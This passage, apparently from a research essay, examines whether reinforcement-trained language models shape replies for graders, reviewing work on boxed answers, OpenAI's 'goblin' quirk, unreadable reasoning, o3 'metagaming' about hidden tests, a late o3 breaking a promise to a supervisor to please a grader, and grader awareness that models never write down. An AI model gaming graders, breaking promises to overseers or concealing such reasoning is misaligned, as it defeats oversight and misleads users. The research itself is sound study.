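The sentence about grading is the most useful of these changes, but the tester would need to compare it with an irrelevant sentence such as "It's raining here", since any chatty addition makes a prompt look less like a competition problem. For example, if boxed answers appeared in 30% of replies to the original prompt, 25% with the sentence about rain and 10% with the sentence about grading, the 15-point difference between the two added sentences would be evidence that the model had been writing for a grader.

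However, a capable model may not believe the sentence. In transcripts that Højmark and colleagues selected as examples, one model sided with users because it thought graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between a grader and users as a test, and wrote its code the way users wanted. A model that cares a great deal about graders could therefore pass such a test by guessing what the tester hopes to see.

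The explanations can also be true together. A model might think about graders only when the wording of a prompt resembles a test, and that thought might then lead it to box its answer.

### The goblins

The best-documented case of a rewarded style spreading to other replies involves metaphors rather than the marking of answers. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched.

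OpenAI traced the model's habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which added a system prompt asking for playful language. A training reward meant to encourage this personality tended to favour responses that mentioned creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward gave higher scores to responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other responses to the same problems. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions of the creatures increased in responses with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without it.

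Two rates can rise by the same proportion and remain far apart. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the goblins, so goblins were about 78 times as common in a Nerdy reply as in any other. Suppose the rate of goblins in Nerdy replies doubled from 4% to 8%. At the same ratio, the rate in other replies would double from about 0.05% to 0.1%. The ratio k that Wichers and colleagues use, which compares increases in percentage points, would then be only 0.013. But a third of all goblins appeared outside Nerdy replies, because there were 39 times as many other replies as Nerdy ones. A similar increase in boxes could be tiny in any one conversation and still affect many people.

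Research on inoculation prompting helps explain why the Nerdy prompt did not keep the habit from spreading. The part OpenAI published includes instructions to be playful but doesn't mention creatures. Similarly, Tan and colleagues' prompt about Spanish did not prevent the use of capital letters from spreading.

Later training probably made the overuse of "goblin" worse. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. It describes a loop in which a model produces a rewarded quirk more often, developers reuse its responses as training examples, and the next round of training strengthens the quirk. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt for Codex,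 its coding tool. Boxed answers could spread through the same loop if developers fine-tune a chatbot on responses from a maths-trained model.

This account doesn't require the model to have considered a grader. If it had been mentioning goblins to earn the Nerdy reward, it should have done so only where that reward applied. Their increase in other replies looks much more like a habit, though this is an inference because OpenAI didn't examine what the model represented internally. The reward was also for style, not for a format that a checker needs. Boxed answers could spread in the same way, but the goblin case doesn't show how far.

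### What readers lost when only the answer counted

A model that learned to write for a checker that reads only the final answer would have no incentive to keep its working readable. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave an early example in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths, with a reward for right answers and a small KL penalty. Its solutions became longer as it solved each question in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

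Kirchner and colleagues then gave people 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. People could reliably judge the starting model's solutions. They were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions, especially on questions that the model often got wrong, where readers most need to spot mistakes.

To restore readability, the researchers added a second grader, a much smaller model called a verifier that learned to predict whether a solution was right. The larger model earned rewards in a helpful role for right solutions that convinced the verifier, and in a sneaky role for wrong solutions that convinced it. After several rounds, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as they could judge the starting model's. The helpful model was more accurate than the starting model, but less accurate than the one trained only for right answers.

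In the unintelligible solutions, the model had stopped writing for people, but it wasn't writing for a grader in any useful sense either, because the checker evaluated only the answer. A grader that evaluated the whole text shaped the helpful solutions, and people found those easier to check. Writing for a grader can therefore help readers when the grader needs some of the same things they do.

More recent work finds that the loss of readability is common but far from universal. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, with rewards that depended only on the final answer. They tested the reasoning in two ways:

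- Sufficiency measures whether the reasoning leads a reader to one clear answer. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning, then ask another model to work it out, once with the question and once without. The reasoning scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 if they don't.
- Causal importance measures whether the model uses its reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off at each point and measure how far the probability of the final answer is from its value after the full reasoning. The score is the average of these distances.

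In the coffee problem, "sugar is 7 of the 20 parts, and 7/20 of 120 is" would probably lead another model to 42 with or without the question. "Add the parts and scale the total" would lead it to 42 only if it could also see the question. If the model already gave 42 a 95% chance before reasoning and a 96% chance afterwards, the reasoning would have almost no causal importance.

Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks during training, and causal importance fell on 19. Both improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both scores ended up below 0.15, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well, so the reasoning seems to have contributed little to the model's accuracy.

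These problems were fairly easy to fix. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks with scores near zero and fine-tuned the model on 64 explanations from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. Average sufficiency then reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1 without the explanations. Adding sufficiency to the reward also raised it, with no clear loss of accuracy. The measure is generous, because reasoning that consistently leads to a wrong answer still scores 1. It also applies to the reasoning, which many chatbots keep separate from the reply. Still, rewarding right answers evidently doesn't reliably produce text that a reader can follow, and a model's reasoning can become vague even if the model hasn't learned to address graders.

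### Models that reason about their scores

Some models reason explicitly about how they will be scored. In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya call this metagaming, which they define as reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario the task describes. They studied part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of responses stating that the model might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming in general also increased on hard engineering tasks. Longer reasoning can't explain all of the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where reasoning length hardly changed.

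In the paper's examples, the model reasons about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code, or whether a program will search its response for certain keywords. A model that reasons this way about keywords could easily conclude that a grader requires a boxed answer.

Metagaming seems rare in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies they sampled and about 0.01% of internal Codex conversations. If 1% of ChatGPT replies contained an unrequested box, replies with confirmed metagaming could account for at most 3% of those boxes. But these rates include only metagaming that reviewers could recognise in the model's written reasoning, and a model may think about graders without writing about them.

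### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to get around this by changing what models believe. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and the other copy read the reverse. Neither set of documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

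gap = rate of double quotes when the grader wants them − rate when users want them

A positive gap means the model agrees with the grader. If quotation marks were just a habit, or depended only on the kind of task, the gap should be close to zero.

Researchers tested three choices of coding style on 14 sets of tasks, using four copies of o3 saved during its reinforcement learning. The average gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or European law. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap changed comparatively little.

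In another experiment, with a more serious conflict, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed it to finish the task. A late copy of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks a grader wants, even in matters of presentation. The method is imperfect, though. When Højmark and colleagues tested it on a model they had trained to please users, the results still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training and to the original model's preference for the grader. A constant bias like this wouldn't explain why o3's gap grew.

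The results also come from programming tasks and from versions of o3 without safety training. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model may reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training but, in ordinary chat, rely on a sense of what pleases users. The documents also stated exactly what the grader rewarded, whereas a model trained on maths would have to work out that its grader checks for boxed answers.

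The same method would suit answer markers well. One copy would read that graders want boxes and readers want plain sentences, and the other would read the opposite. Since boxes are probably rare in chat, it would make sense to measure the gap as Højmark and colleagues do, in log-odds, where

log-odds = ln(rate / (1 − rate))

An increase from 0.1% to 1% is less than one percentage point, but in log-odds it is about as large as an increase from 20% to 72% (2.3 units).

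### What ignored requests can tell us

The most obvious argument that models write for graders is that they sometimes do so against the user's wishes. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a late copy of o3 was asked for an odd number but also received data suggesting that a grader would reward even ones. The model explicitly set the request aside to satisfy the grader. The models that Chang and colleagues trained on boxed answers often kept using boxes when the prompt asked for "####". NVIDIA's Nemotron model quoted a nonexistent instruction to box its answer, which may reflect how its answers used to be graded.

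The o3 transcript is good evidence, though the researchers picked it as a striking example. Chang and colleagues' result is weaker evidence than it looks. A request for "####" is also a strong hint about where a grader will look, so a model trying to satisfy the grader should have followed it. These models boxed their answers instead, which disobeyed the user and lost marks under strict scoring. We would expect this from a habit of boxing answers, or from a model that treats any school maths problem as a cue for a box.

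The grader explanation could still be correct if the model has a fixed representation of its grader that the prompt doesn't change. But it would then predict almost the same behavior as the habit explanation, and we would need evidence from inside the model to distinguish the two. The simpler explanations also account more easily for the differences between Chang and colleagues' runs, since the same rewards and prompts produced one model that followed the request and four that often didn't.

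The 32B model trained with DAPO used fewer boxes on quiz questions than the smaller models did. If boxes were meant for graders, we might expect the opposite, because larger models should be better at recognising a test. However, the 32B model had probably trained with a different answer marker.

### When a box helps a person

A box can also help a reader find the answer, so a model might learn to use it for that reason. A worked solution to the coffee problem contains the numbers 7, 13, 20, 120 and 42, and a pupil who skims it needs to know which one to write down. DeepSeek may have had this in mind when it asked for boxes in R1's readable examples.

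A box around the final answer is most useful when a long calculation ends in one short result and the interface displays the box properly. It adds nothing to a one-sentence reply, and it could mislead someone who asks whether to leave a job, because a boxed "Yes" makes a matter of judgement look settled.

Finding an answer is also different from checking it. Kirchner and colleagues told people to judge the whole solution, so a box around the last number would have been little help. If the reasoning is as vague as in some of Yu and colleagues' examples, a box may even make things worse by drawing attention to an answer the reader can't check. Timing readers with and without answer markers would be a simple way to find out how much the markers help, but we know of no study that has done this.

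A box around the final answer to a long physics calculation is very weak evidence of who the model is writing for, because a considerate human author might have added one too. A box around a gift suggestion probably isn't there to help the reader, but it could still be a habit rather than an attempt to address a grader.

### Suppressing the thought of a grader

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, reports the result that comes closest to separating the three explanations. Anthropic looked for signs that the model was aware of being graded during training on coding tasks. Its main tool translates a model's internal activity into sentences. Those sentences can be false, so Anthropic also checked the findings against directions in the model's activity associated with being graded.

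In tasks where the grader was a model that seemed easy to exploit, signs of grader awareness became more common during training. The activity of the model being trained usually indicated only that a grader existed, but sometimes it indicated that the model was considering how to satisfy one. The model almost never wrote these thoughts down. Anthropic also counted references in the model's reasoning to instructions that didn't exist, which may be another sign of grader awareness, and these became more common too. Nemotron's invented instruction about boxes would have counted as one of these references.

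Anthropic then used steering to suppress the activity associated with graders. The model became less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, to draw attention to its own good conduct, or to announce that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, most of all when the researchers suppressed the direction most specific to exploiting a judge. The steering mainly changed how the model presented its work and had little effect on how it solved the problem. We would expect these results if the model had adopted those habits partly for a grader.

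A second experiment suggests that prompts matter too. Anthropic rewrote training prompts to include more realistic requests and parts of the software that surrounds the deployed model. The same habits became less common, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else in the original prompts must have encouraged the habits. In transcripts from Anthropic's own use of the model, grader awareness was low overall.

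Even the steering experiment doesn't fully separate the thought of a grader from the thought of training. To find one of the directions, Anthropic compared the model's activity after "The Assistant is writing code:" with its activity after a version that mentioned a training environment and being graded. Suppressing that direction might also weaken the model's general sense that it is doing a training task, and responding to that sense is closer to recognising a cue than to writing for a reader.

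There are also good reasons not to apply the result directly to boxed answers. Anthropic studied a different version of the model from the one it released, and the graders that mattered most were models whose scores could be raised by a well-chosen phrase. Persuasive wording has no effect on a program that searches for `\boxed{}`, and a model can learn to pass that check without representing the program as a reader.

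Researchers could run both of Anthropic's experiments on Zeng and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B, which boxes quiz answers without being asked. In one, they would suppress any grader-related activity they could find in the model. In the other, they would rewrite the quiz questions as chat messages. If only the rewriting made boxes rarer, the model would probably be responding to the quiz format. If neither did, boxing would seem to be a general habit. If suppression made boxes rarer and suppressing unrelated activity didn't, that would be the first direct evidence that a model boxes its answers for a grader.
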